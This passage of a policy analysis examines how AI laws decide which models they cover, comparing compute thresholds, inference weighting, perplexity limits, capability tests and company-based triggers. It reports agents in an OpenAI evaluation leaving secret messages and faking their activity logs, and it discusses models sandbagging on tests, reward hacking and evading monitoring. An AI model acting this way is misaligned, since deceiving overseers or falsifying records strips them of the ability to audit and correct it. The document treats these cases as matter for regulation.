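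SB 53 requires a report only if the model is a frontier model, which depends on compute, and the event fits one of four descriptions, which National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) summarises. Three of them require actual harm: death or injury from unauthorised access to a model's parameters, death or injury from the developer losing control of a model, or a catastrophic risk coming about. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), a risk is catastrophic if it involves at least 50 people dying, a chemical or biological weapon, or losses of over $1 billion. Nobody has reported a death, an injury or losses on that scale from the Hugging Face breach, so it would not have fit any of these three descriptions even if the models had used 10²⁸ FLOP.

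The fourth description, which requires no injury, covers a frontier model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This is the closest fit, because Mission Local reports that the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that reading is open to doubt, since the statute excuses deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and OpenAI was testing for hacking. However, the deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, which leaves a developer plenty of room to decide that nothing needs reporting, an outcome the state's officials accepted.

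The table below separates the two conditions. It omits the deception clause and is based on the assumption that legislators could change either the compute threshold or the definition.

| | Current definition of an incident | Definition widened to any serious loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Line at 10²⁶ | Not reportable, whatever the model's size | Reportable if one of the models exceeded 10²⁶ |
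| Line at 10²⁵ | Not reportable, whatever the model's size | Reportable if one of the models exceeded 10²⁵ |

Widening the definition would probably have been enough without lowering the compute threshold, which would have changed nothing on its own. This is because the forum post suggests that GPT-5.6 may have reached 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. OpenAI has not published a figure for it or for the unreleased model.

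The vetoed SB 1047 also suggests that the compute line was not the obstacle to covering the breach. The bill used the same 10²⁶ line and added a minimum cost, yet its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that it would have covered the breach. He pointed to the bill's "multiple state pathways". Its other provisions included outside audits and a required means of shutting models down.

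At the hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, called it "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met the law's "thresholds" when it passed, which could support the opposite view. Mission Local takes her to mean the thresholds for incident reports. If she meant compute, outside estimates contradict her, since *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) described a few models as already above 10²⁶ in October 2025.

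The compute threshold could still matter in other cases. Mission Local notes that Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents, which SB 53 did not cover either. If the legislature widened the definition but kept the 10²⁶ threshold, Anthropic would have to report a break-in by a model above the threshold but could choose whether to report the same break-in by one of the frontier-advancing models below it.

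### California's November review

CalMatters reported that in September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the state's AI law, including how to add "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the events that companies must report. The state's Government Operations Agency produced the resulting document, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with the emergency services office and four outside experts. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* dates it to 16 November, two days before the governor presented it.

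The recommendations go beyond transparency. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), a reprint of the governor's announcement, lists state safety standards, independent testing throughout development, power to order an emergency shutdown, and limits on AI systems that design their successors. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the agencies want broader incident reporting, with a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days. They also want developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, which would give the state a new compute figure separate from any model's training total.

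Neither list of recommendations includes a replacement for 10²⁶. The California Department of Technology's separate annual review also covers whether to replace that number. The November recommendations are not binding, and the legislature would have to pass them.

### Better pre-training

Judging by McCandlish's disclosure, a developer can reach the frontier with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Several changes have made the compute total a less reliable guide to a model's ability, and the total reflects some of these changes more fully than others.

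Training compute doesn't reflect improvements in pre-training methods. The most striking sign of such improvements is METR's finding that OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. How strong this evidence is depends on how fast OpenAI's training compute was growing before 2026.

Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by the same amount, and that OpenAI's largest runs grew fourfold a year until 2025. For compute alone to make loss fall seven times as fast, the runs would have to grow by a factor of 4⁷, or about 16,000, each year. The required growth would be even larger in practice, because real scaling curves flatten as loss falls. No company could do that, so nearly all the acceleration would have to come from better methods and data.

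However, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in pre-training loss, which suggests that OpenAI did not scale its pre-training much in those years. If its runs grew only 30 percent a year, a pace seven times as fast would mean growing them by 1.3⁷, or about sixfold, each year, which a rich company can afford. The sevenfold figure could therefore reflect mostly new methods or mostly a return to bigger runs, and a compute threshold would register a return to bigger runs. A regulator can't tell which explanation is right without knowing the training compute behind each point on OpenAI's chart.

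Mixture-of-experts designs are a more specific example. By the forum post's estimate, a model with eight times as many parameters as it uses per token gets about three times as much out of its training compute as a dense model, and one with thirty times as many gets about six times as much. At that rate, a model with the thirtyfold ratio trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would perform like a dense model trained with about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Moving from the eightfold ratio to the thirtyfold one would make each operation about twice as effective without increasing the total number of operations. According to the post, the full gain is unlikely to hold in a run short of data.

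### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

The total includes the compute used for reinforcement learning, but that compute has often been small relative to its effect. Ruiloba Portilla cites a tenfold "compute equivalent gain" for reasoning models on GPQA and two sets of mathematics problems, meaning that a model without reasoning training would have needed ten times the training compute to match them.

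A developer could pre-train a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and spend another tenth of that on reinforcement learning, for a total of 9.9 × 10²⁴, just under the European threshold. On questions of this kind, the model would perform like one trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the Californian threshold. The gain on other tasks may be much smaller, and part of the tenfold figure comes from the longer answers that reasoning models write, not from the training.

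This source of drift should shrink as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning, because the training compute total will grow along with ability. The same isn't true of longer reasoning at deployment, where a user can make up for an order of magnitude less training compute with somewhat more than an order of magnitude more inference compute, none of which counts toward the threshold.

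### Training on what a model has produced

Ruiloba Portilla considers Ord's second argument about inference harder to dismiss than his first, which concerns deployed models. In the second, a developer gives a model a large inference budget so that it produces better answers than it could quickly, then trains a model of about the same size to produce those answers directly. The new model is better to begin with, so the same inference budget yields still better answers, and the developer repeats the cycle. Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification. AlphaGo Zero worked in a similar way, using search to find better moves than the network produced on its own.

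The cycle can continue only while the extra inference produces better answers and the developer can identify them. Developers can check who won a game, whether a proof is valid and whether a program works. They have no such test for essays and business plans, so errors there could build up from one generation to the next.

Nobody outside the companies can see whether they run this cycle at scale, but Ruiloba Portilla looked for its preconditions in public data. The first is a model that needs little compute to run. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that the best balance between a model's size and its training data is roughly 20 training tokens per parameter, a result known as the Chinchilla scaling law. At 10²⁵ FLOP, that means a model with about 290 billion parameters trained on 5.8 trillion tokens. A developer could instead use the same compute to train a model with 145 billion parameters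 on 11.5 trillion tokens. The smaller model would be somewhat less capable than the larger one, but it would need half as much computation to generate each token.

Developers have been training smaller models on more tokens, relative to what the scaling law recommends for their training compute. Ruiloba Portilla compared models' parameter counts, including only active parameters for mixture-of-experts models, with the recommended number. The ratio fell by about 42% a year, and the number of training tokens rose above the recommended amount over the same period.

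The trend could also arise because companies with many customers want models that are cheap to run, whether or not they train on the output. The trend may not last. De Vries, whose estimate Ruiloba Portilla cites, puts the smallest workable model at around 30 percent of the recommended size. If the ratio of actual to recommended size is multiplied by 0.58 each year, models would go from the recommended size to that limit in a little over two years. Sardana and colleagues put the limit much further away, at 10,000 training tokens per parameter.

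The other precondition is cheap output. Ruiloba Portilla's median estimate is that prices fall 73-fold a year. At that rate, a collection of worked solutions that cost $1 million to generate would cost about $14,000 a year later. The estimate is very sensitive to how the data are handled. Weighting the same data differently gives 32,000-fold, and leaving out one group of results distorted by the first expensive reasoning model gives a more cautious 27-fold. Epoch AI's estimates for various tests range from 9-fold to 900-fold, with a median of 50-fold. All these figures are for prices, which depend on profit margins as well as computation.

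Cheaper output makes the cycle more attractive, but it isn't evidence that anyone has completed it. Developers do train on text written by models, for example with Tülu and DeepSeek's R1, but it is unclear how much of the recent progress comes from repeating the process.

Europe's rules would count much of this computation, since the Commission includes the passes that generate private synthetic data, but they count it separately for each model. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model and 2 × 10²⁴ to generate its training data, then generates the next model's data with that model, and so on for five generations. Each model's total is 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the threshold for presuming systemic risk, although the five models together use 4 × 10²⁵. Each total leaves out the compute that trained the earlier models because the Commission excludes parent models in distillation.

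If the developer continued training the previous model's parameters instead of starting afresh, the Commission would add the earlier compute, and the second generation would already be at 1.6 × 10²⁵. The Commission might also treat the whole series as one model under its broad definition of a lifecycle. In California, the compute used to generate data may not count, because SB 53 doesn't mention it.

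### Picking out the leading models

These causes of drift all lead capable models to fall below the threshold, but growth in training runs has the opposite effect. The forum author expects the largest models to go from 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 to 2 × 10²⁸ in 2028, a fifteenfold increase. If that happens, many more models will exceed 10²⁶, including the ordinary products of companies well behind the leaders. A fixed threshold would then miss fewer of the most capable models but also catch far more of the others.

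Erben and colleagues recommend using training compute only to pick out the leading 10 to 20 models, so that regulators can examine them more closely. This requires the ranking to be roughly right among models of the same period, but it doesn't require every model above some total to be dangerous. Better methods distort a ranking less than they distort a fixed threshold, because they spread quickly between companies and improve all the leading models together. Ruiloba Portilla's results support this use, since models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget, although better methods in the newer models probably account for part of that lead.

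Neither of the current thresholds selects 10 to 20 models. By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, while only a few were above 10²⁶ FLOP that October. A threshold that selected 10 to 20 would have had to be between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 and change afterwards.

McCandlish's statement bears on whether training compute ranks models correctly, as well as on where the threshold should sit. If some Claude models led the field with less than 10²⁶ FLOP while rivals used several times as much, then compute ranks those models too low, and moving the threshold would not fix that. The harm could be modest. If three of the twenty leading models were missed this way, the threshold would still catch the other seventeen, and the three would belong to a company that the law already covers. The problem would be more serious if the missed models belonged to a company with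 nothing above the threshold, such as one that had trained its best model on the outputs of another company's model. SB 53 would not require that company to publish a transparency report, or to tell the state if its model broke into another firm's servers, no matter how broadly the legislature redefined an incident.

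## Choosing a repair for the training-compute trigger

A developer can now build three kinds of capable model, or try to, without using 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute:

- A looped model. The 30-billion-parameter model takes 8.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train with four loops, and its provider runs it with 32 loops after release.
- A model given heavy inference. It has 100 billion active parameters and took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Customers let it write 10 million tokens on one task, which takes 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.
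- A student of a stronger model. Its training took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, including the generation of the answers it learned from. Training the teacher that wrote those answers took 5 × 10²⁵.

None of these models triggers the European presumption or any of the state laws. The looped model is the least worrying, because extra loops after training have mostly not helped. Heavy inference and distillation have both produced large gains. *The Inference Gap* cites DeepSeek-R1, which took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1.

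Besides covering these cases, a good trigger lets developers know before release whether it applies to them, and it lets outsiders check this. It also costs small companies little and is hard to game. Every proposal so far fails to meet at least one of these criteria.

### A lower line

The simplest repair is to lower the threshold. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a 2026 proposal written mainly for the US federal government, would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the states' threshold. It would apply only to companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. These companies would have to publish test results and regular risk reports, hire an independent evaluator and secure their systems. The government could block a dangerous deployment.

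The lower threshold would probably cover the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. It might still miss some Claude models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has said that many of that year's releases used far less than that, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

All three example models would still not be covered. A threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would cover them, but at Heim and Koessler's rental price a run of that size costs about $700,000, which many start-ups can afford.

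A lower threshold would also become outdated. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, cite estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year. At those rates, performance that once took 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10²⁵ after 1.3 to 3.3 years, and legislators would have to lower the threshold again.

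David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized the proposed 10²⁵-FLOP threshold on 30 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he pointed out that the leading models use about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times as much, so the rule could reach developers of much weaker systems. It would also give large laboratories an advantage, because they can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

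This is a good argument against using a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold on its own, since renting the chips for such a run costs only about $7 million. It is a weak argument against Anthropic's proposal, which also has a company test that Sacks's objection, as EconoTimes reports it, does not mention. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a $100 million research budget could train a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and have no obligations under the proposal.

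The objection still has some force for large companies behind the frontier. In a September post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to stop pretending that they need evaluators to "police competitors who aren't even at the frontier". Under Anthropic's proposal, a company with $600 million in AI revenue would have to hire an evaluator for a mediocre model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But some Claude models advanced the frontier with less than a tenth of the compute that outsiders estimate for the largest runs, so a regulator can't assume that a model trained with far less than 10²⁷ FLOP is harmless.

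### Adding inference to the total

The inference FLOP for one task are too few to matter in a training total, but adding the logarithms gives inference more influence.

Suppose a model's score rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in training compute, and by 0.7 of that amount (Ord's rule of thumb) with each tenfold increase in the inference compute spent on a task. Two models with the same value of log(training compute) + 0.7 × log(inference compute) would then have the same score, however they divide their compute between the two. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues give the idea some theoretical support with a model in which reasoning is a partly random search through a network of skills and accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of inference compute.

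A legislature could turn this into a rule that covers a model when

log₁₀ T + 0.7 × log₁₀ (I ÷ I₀) > 25

where T is training compute, I is the inference compute allowed for one task, and I₀ is the compute for an ordinary answer. If an ordinary answer has 1,000 tokens, the model with 100 billion active parameters needs 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write it. For the heavy-inference example, the sum is

log₁₀ (8 × 10²⁴) + 0.7 × log₁₀ (2 × 10¹⁸ ÷ 2 × 10¹⁴) = 24.9 + 0.7 × 4 = 27.7.

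The rule covers the model and gives it an effective training compute of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, almost four times the forum estimate for the largest runs of 2026. That is hard to believe of a model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The result also depends heavily on two choices that the legislature would have to make, the weight and the length of an ordinary answer. Earlier research put the weight between 0.5 and 1, and the sum rises from 26.9 to 28.9 across that range. If an ordinary answer has 100,000 tokens, as it might for a reasoning model, the sum at a weight of 0.7 is 26.3.

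The rule fails more clearly for small models. The table shows how much inference a model would need to reach the European threshold, assuming an ordinary answer is 1,000 tokens and using Heim and Koessler's price for chips.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Chip rental | Inference needed, as a multiple of an ordinary answer | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | $700,000 | 27 | 27,000 |
| 10²³ | $70,000 | 720 | 720,000 |
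| 10²² | $7,000 | 19,000 | 19 million |

AISI allows agents 50 million tokens per attempt in its own tests. Under this rule, a model trained for $7,000 would count as a frontier model as soon as its users had the same allowance, although nobody expects it to perform like one. The formula doesn't account for gains from inference compute levelling off. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* explains that on charts of mathematics and programming benchmarks, a line that looks straight over a few orders of magnitude is the middle of an S-curve, which flattens at both ends. A single weight can therefore hold only over a short stretch of the curve.

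The rule would cover the looped model for a bad reason, since it would count the extra loops even if they made the model worse. Running 32 loops instead of four multiplies the model's computation per token by 7.2, which adds 0.7 × log₁₀ 7.2 = 0.6 to its sum, raising it from 24.9 to 25.5. The rule would then treat the model as three times over the European line. The student would cross the line once its answers were 2.7 times the ordinary length, and its teacher would not affect the result.

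Ord doubts that legislators should rely on such a formula, even though it is his own rule of thumb. A user can spend 1,000 times the normal compute on a hard mathematics problem and the normal amount on an easy question, so a deployed model has no single value of I. His more basic objection is legal. Compute thresholds let a regulator decide which models are themselves dangerous, but a threshold that includes inference would depend on how someone uses the model, which the provider of an open model could not know in advance.

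Companies could also avoid the rule easily. If it applies to the compute in one request, a customer can split the 10-million-token task into a hundred requests of 100,000 tokens and pass the results from one to the next.

### A separate limit on post-training

Long reasoning helps a model most after reinforcement learning has taught it to reason at length, so a regulator could watch for that training instead of the inference. MIRI's proposed treaty has a separate limit for post-training. The treaty is meant to stop development, and its main limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would already make all three example models illegal. A domestic law could instead attach duties to any model whose post-training compute exceeds some smaller figure.

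Ord sketches a variant of the law that covers every model pre-trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, plus every model above a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, that its developer has post-trained to benefit from heavy inference. DeepSeek-R1 would fall under the second part. Ord concedes that this rule is more complicated and less clear-cut, since someone has to decide which post-training counts.

A FLOP limit would avoid that judgment. DeepSeek's post-training of R1 took an estimated fifth of the total compute, or about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, so a limit of 10²³ would have caught it. The heavy-inference model would exceed the same limit if reinforcement learning took as little as 1.25 percent of its total training compute.

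Distillation needs much less compute. A developer who fine-tunes a student with 100 billion active parameters on 10 billion tokens of a teacher's answers uses 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, far below the limit. Further training to add loops also takes little compute. For a 30-billion-parameter model with eight loops, a conversion as short as the one by You, Fu and colleagues would take about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Developers could also move some of the work into pre-training. If they mix worked solutions from a reasoning model into the pre-training data, the new model learns part of the skill before post-training begins. OpenAI acknowledges that algorithmic progress can blur the line between training phases. An auditor with the training logs could still find the reinforcement learning runs, but the developer would decide how to label them.

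Post-training also makes models safer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to be helpful, honest and harmless as well as to solve science problems and write code. If a limit counted every post-training operation, a company near the limit would have a reason to cut safety training first, because safety training adds nothing to benchmark scores.

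### A limit on perplexity

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of two is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pre-training loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower perplexity means a stronger model.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". No developer would cross a limit until researchers had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as finding a successor to the current method, which is to read a model's written reasoning. An OpenAI model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 was the first to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

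This is a proposal for a voluntary speed limit, but a legislature could attach legal duties to the same number. That would fix one weakness of compute thresholds, because when a developer finds a way to reach the same loss with half the FLOP, the compute total halves but perplexity stays the same. Perplexity would also be a sensible measure for the looped model, provided the evaluator measured it at the loop count that customers use, since running 32 loops would lower it only if they improved the model's predictions.

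Perplexity works poorly in the other two cases. OpenAI lists as one of the measure's weaknesses that written reasoning greatly improves ability without reducing perplexity. Likewise, a student model fine-tuned on a stronger model's answers keeps roughly the same base model and the same perplexity.

Kaplan's reply on 4 December depended on this gap. IT之家 reports the figures he gave for OpenAI's models, with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number.

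| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, which was more capable. Kaplan found the same pattern in Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

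Kaplan also expects that, under a limit, companies that can't improve pre-training would rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach an agent to maximize its reward instead of doing its task. Anthropic's automated tests found less misalignment in models with larger pre-training runs, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This supports Kaplan's argument only weakly, because larger models are also better at noticing that they are being tested. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, a short commentary on the exchange, Lorica (2026) raises a second problem, that companies could use a pause at the limit to find better training methods and then move faster once it ended.

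Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Using 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, Ivanov fitted a line that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its base model's perplexity and its release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose 6.9 points a year, while the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year. If the result carries over to the leading closed models, a cap on perplexity would slow progress by at most about half. The slowdown could be smaller, because companies under a cap would shift effort from pre-training to other methods.

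A fixed number would also need frequent revision. Cotra and Denain calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. A drop from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70 takes five or six months at the faster pace and would take around three years at the slower one. A legislature that needs a year to pass a bill could not keep up with the faster pace.

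Outsiders can easily check the perplexity of an open model by running it on text that its developer could not have used in training. Closed models are harder to check. OpenAI measures its models on its own codebase, which it cannot easily share with rivals, and thezvi objects that different tokenisers, training data and methods produce different scores. Ivanov's results suggest that the problem is manageable, because after adjusting for tokenisers, the main result hardly changed whether the test text was code, web pages or a miscellaneous mix.

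Deliberate manipulation is the harder problem. Ivanov points out that a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity but can still be arbitrarily capable. A company would choose a less obvious method, such as training its model to be slightly overconfident on the kind of text the regulator uses.

### Testing what the model can do

Legislators care about what a model can do, and a capability test measures that directly. A tester who finds that the student can break into a well-defended network doesn't need to know who trained it or with how many operations. The test also works for the looped model if the tester runs that model with as many loops as the provider offers.

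When a model relies on heavy inference, its test results depend on the inference budget. *The Inference Gap* notes that small models with extended reasoning can outperform models fourteen times larger running at standard settings, and proposes that developers run dangerous-capability tests at the maximum inference budget they will offer. It also describes a security agent built on a model below the compute threshold. At a standard budget and without tools, the model scores below the level that testers consider dangerous. With web access and the ability to run code, it maps a target's weak points, tries attacks and looks up newly disclosed vulnerabilities. Testers therefore have to give the model the same tools its customers can give it.

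The 2025 *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written by a working group that Governor Newsom convened after he vetoed SB 1047, recommended against relying on any one measure. It distinguished thresholds based on the developer, the cost of training, the model's abilities, and its effects after release. It found training compute the most attractive of the cost measures, but best in combination with others, and advised legislators to provide for updating thresholds as the technology changes. California's legislators followed part of this advice in SB 53, which combines compute with revenue but leaves out abilities and effects.

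Combining several factors works if the law specifies how they fit together. If a model must meet all of them, each added factor narrows the rule, and a developer can escape it by failing to meet just one. If meeting any one is enough, each added factor widens the rule and gives developers more to check. The AI Act instead gives the Commission a list of factors to weigh, which covers unexpected cases but makes the outcome harder for providers to predict.

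Kaplan would replace a single perplexity limit with several measures, including capability benchmarks on the finished model, tests of its ability to evade monitoring, and outside auditors who work inside the company. These measures suit a company that already knows the law covers it, but they don't do a trigger's job of telling a small developer whether the law applies.

Developers can learn the result before they release the model, but not before they train it. The cost depends on the test. AISI's cyber suite costs about $3,600 per model, which is little compared with $700,000 for a 10²⁴ FLOP training run, but MirrorCode's largest tasks could cost a third as much as the training. If a law made every developer run the expensive tests to find out whether it was covered, the fear that Sacks expressed about compute would come true.

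Tests are also the easiest trigger to game, because a company can train a model to fail them. Models may also underperform without being trained to. OpenAI expects models in its next range of perplexity to be more aware that they are being tested, and current methods of auditing their alignment to work less well. An independent tester, especially one with access to the model before its final training, can reduce the risk of a company gaming the tests, but not the risk of a model underperforming on its own.

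### Rules for companies

A law's trigger can also depend on who built the model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier statutes should apply to large AI developers rather than to particular models or their uses. A company knows its revenue and research spending long before it releases a model, and auditors check the accounts of listed companies every year. Small developers would be exempt, so Sacks's objection would no longer apply.

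This rule would cover any of the three example models if a company above the line trained it, but none of them if a start-up did, regardless of FLOP count.

Anthropic's proposal combines the two approaches by requiring both a large company and a model above 10²⁵ FLOP, so it would not cover any of the three models even if the largest AI company in the world had built them. An alternative would use the company test to decide which developers are covered, then apply the duties to all their general-purpose models, or to all those above a much lower compute threshold. Large developers could then no longer avoid the duties by distilling, and start-ups would still be exempt.

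Some duties fit only this kind of trigger. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists the essay's legislative proposals, which include risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, independent evaluators with "employee-like access", and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help to develop its successor. An evaluator who works inside a company before a training run starts can't wait for the run's final FLOP total.

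The financial measure affects how easily a company can avoid the rule. SB 53 uses the gross revenue of the company and its affiliates, which leaves little room for argument. Anthropic uses "AI-related revenue", so a company that adds AI to its search engine or office software would have to decide how much of its revenue counts. The $1 billion research test covers a well-funded lab with nothing to sell yet, but companies can book spending on the same chips as research or as serving customers.

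A company rule is weakest where a small team can do dangerous things cheaply. Distillation is the clearest way to do this, since the student model's developer doesn't have to pay to train the teacher. A small developer could also reach the frontier by renting an open model and paying for heavy inference, and its cloud bill, even if large, isn't research spending.

### Duties where the model runs

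If inference makes a model dangerous, the law could place duties on whoever runs it. *The Inference Gap* proposes three changes the EU could adopt as technical annexes to its code of practice. Providers would declare the maximum reasoning budget a customer can set for a single call, test the model at that budget, and, in high-risk applications, keep full logs of its reasoning that auditors could read on request. Signed technical specifications and audit-grade logs would let an outsider confirm the declared budget.

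A provider would know its budget before release, and a regulator could identify the heavy-inference model at once. For the looped model, the result depends on the unit of the budget. A 100,000-token answer takes 1.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP with four loops and 1.3 × 10¹⁷ with 32, so if providers declared budgets in tokens, a regulator would see no change when one of them raised the loop count. Providers would also have to declare FLOP per token or the loop count. Logs would help less, because loops leave no text to record.

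*The Inference Gap* acknowledges that these reforms don't cover the student model, because it gains the teacher's ability without needing extra inference. The student's developer would have to disclose where the training data came from. The scheme also depends on the provider controlling the machines that run the model. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it at any inference budget, so its developer can only state in the documentation what the model does at high budgets.

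Ansari examined how much of this is feasible in September 2026 by rating twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules on inference. For fifteen of them, a major provider already runs the underlying technology commercially. The ratings do not assess whether the technology works well enough for enforcement or withstands attack, so regulators may not be able to use all fifteen yet. A second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms, agreed with Ansari on five, and rated the other two one step less ready.

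The ratings hold when the company running the model cooperates and its users have low or medium skills. None of the twenty is adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning can remove controls built into a model, but controls outside it, such as a cloud platform's power to suspend an account, can remain in place.

The cloud platforms are the natural place for such controls. Egan and Heim argue that the United States should require them to verify the identity of customers who develop advanced AI, as banks do with their customers. Ansari points out that this is much harder for inference. A training customer is usually one large company that books a cluster for months, while inference arrives as a stream of small requests, many of them written by software. Checking these requests also means looking at what people ask, which raises privacy problems that counting rented chips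 does not.

Companies that serve models would bear most of the expense. A start-up that rents access from a large provider could leave most of the logging to that provider, but one that hosts an open model would need to keep its own records. An agent that writes a billion tokens on one problem would generate a lot of data to store.

### A filter or a verdict

Sara Hooker calls compute thresholds shortsighted. In Ansari's summary, she argues that the relation between training compute and risk isn't stable, that more compute doesn't always bring more risk, and that thresholds ignore how people use a model once it is deployed. The cases above support her. GPT-4.5 took more training compute than GPT-5 but was less capable, and o3 beat GPT-4.5 despite having a weaker base model.

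Heim and Koessler would keep compute as a first filter, though it is crude. Pistillo and colleagues, cited by Ansari, also find thresholds practical as long as regulators add capability evaluations and monitoring after release.

The two sides disagree less about the evidence than about what happens when a threshold misses a model. A filter that misses some models is tolerable if another mechanism can catch them, as the Commission's power of designation can in Europe. Hooker's criticism is stronger against the state laws than against the AI Act, because the state laws have no such mechanism and coverage depends on the compute total alone.

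The table shows whether each repair would cover the three example models. The post-training limit is 10²³ FLOP, and the company rule applies without a compute threshold.

| Repair | Looped model run with 32 loops | Model given heavy inference | Student of a stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line at 10²⁵ FLOP | No | No | No |
| Line at 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weighted sum of logarithms | Yes, even if the loops do nothing | Yes, but exaggerates its ability | Only if its answers are long |
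| Limit on post-training | No | Yes, if it had much reinforcement learning | Usually not |
| Limit on perplexity | Only if the loops improve its predictions enough | No | No |
| Tests at the settings customers use | If it is dangerous | If it is dangerous | If it is dangerous |
| Company size | Only if the developer is large | Only if the developer is large | Only if the developer is large |
| Declared inference budgets | Yes in FLOP, no in tokens | Yes | No |

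The practical qualities point in a different direction. The repairs that are cheapest to check are often the ones that miss the most.

| Repair | Known before release? | Can outsiders check it? | Cost to small developers | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower line | Yes, before training | Yes, from chip records | High if it stands alone | Distil, or stop just below it |
| Weighted sum | Only if the provider controls the budget | Partly | High, because it covers very small models | Split a task into many requests |
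| Limit on post-training | Yes | With training logs | Low | Move reasoning data into pre-training |
| Limit on perplexity | Yes, after pre-training | Easily for open models | Low | Worsen predictions on the test text |
| Capability tests | Yes, after training | Yes, with access to the model | From a few thousand dollars to hundreds of thousands | Train the model to fail |
| Company size | Yes, from last year's accounts | Yes, for listed companies | None | Reclassify revenue or spending |
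| Declared budgets | Yes, for hosted models | With logs | Moderate for those who host models | Release the model openly |

Capability tests cover the widest range of cases, but another rule has to decide which developers take them. A company-based trigger can do this for large developers with almost no burden on anyone else, and it lets a regulator examine models of any size from the companies with the most compute for inference. A training-compute trigger is then needed only to find small companies that have trained large models. Legislators could make the two triggers alternatives, with a small company's duties starting only once an independent test finds a dangerous ability.

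A small company that distils a strong model would meet neither trigger. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind the American leaders, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them closely. Besides distilling models, followers can copy proven efficiency gains, train on the same reinforcement learning tasks and steal secrets, so a duty to disclose the origin of training data would address at most part of the problem.

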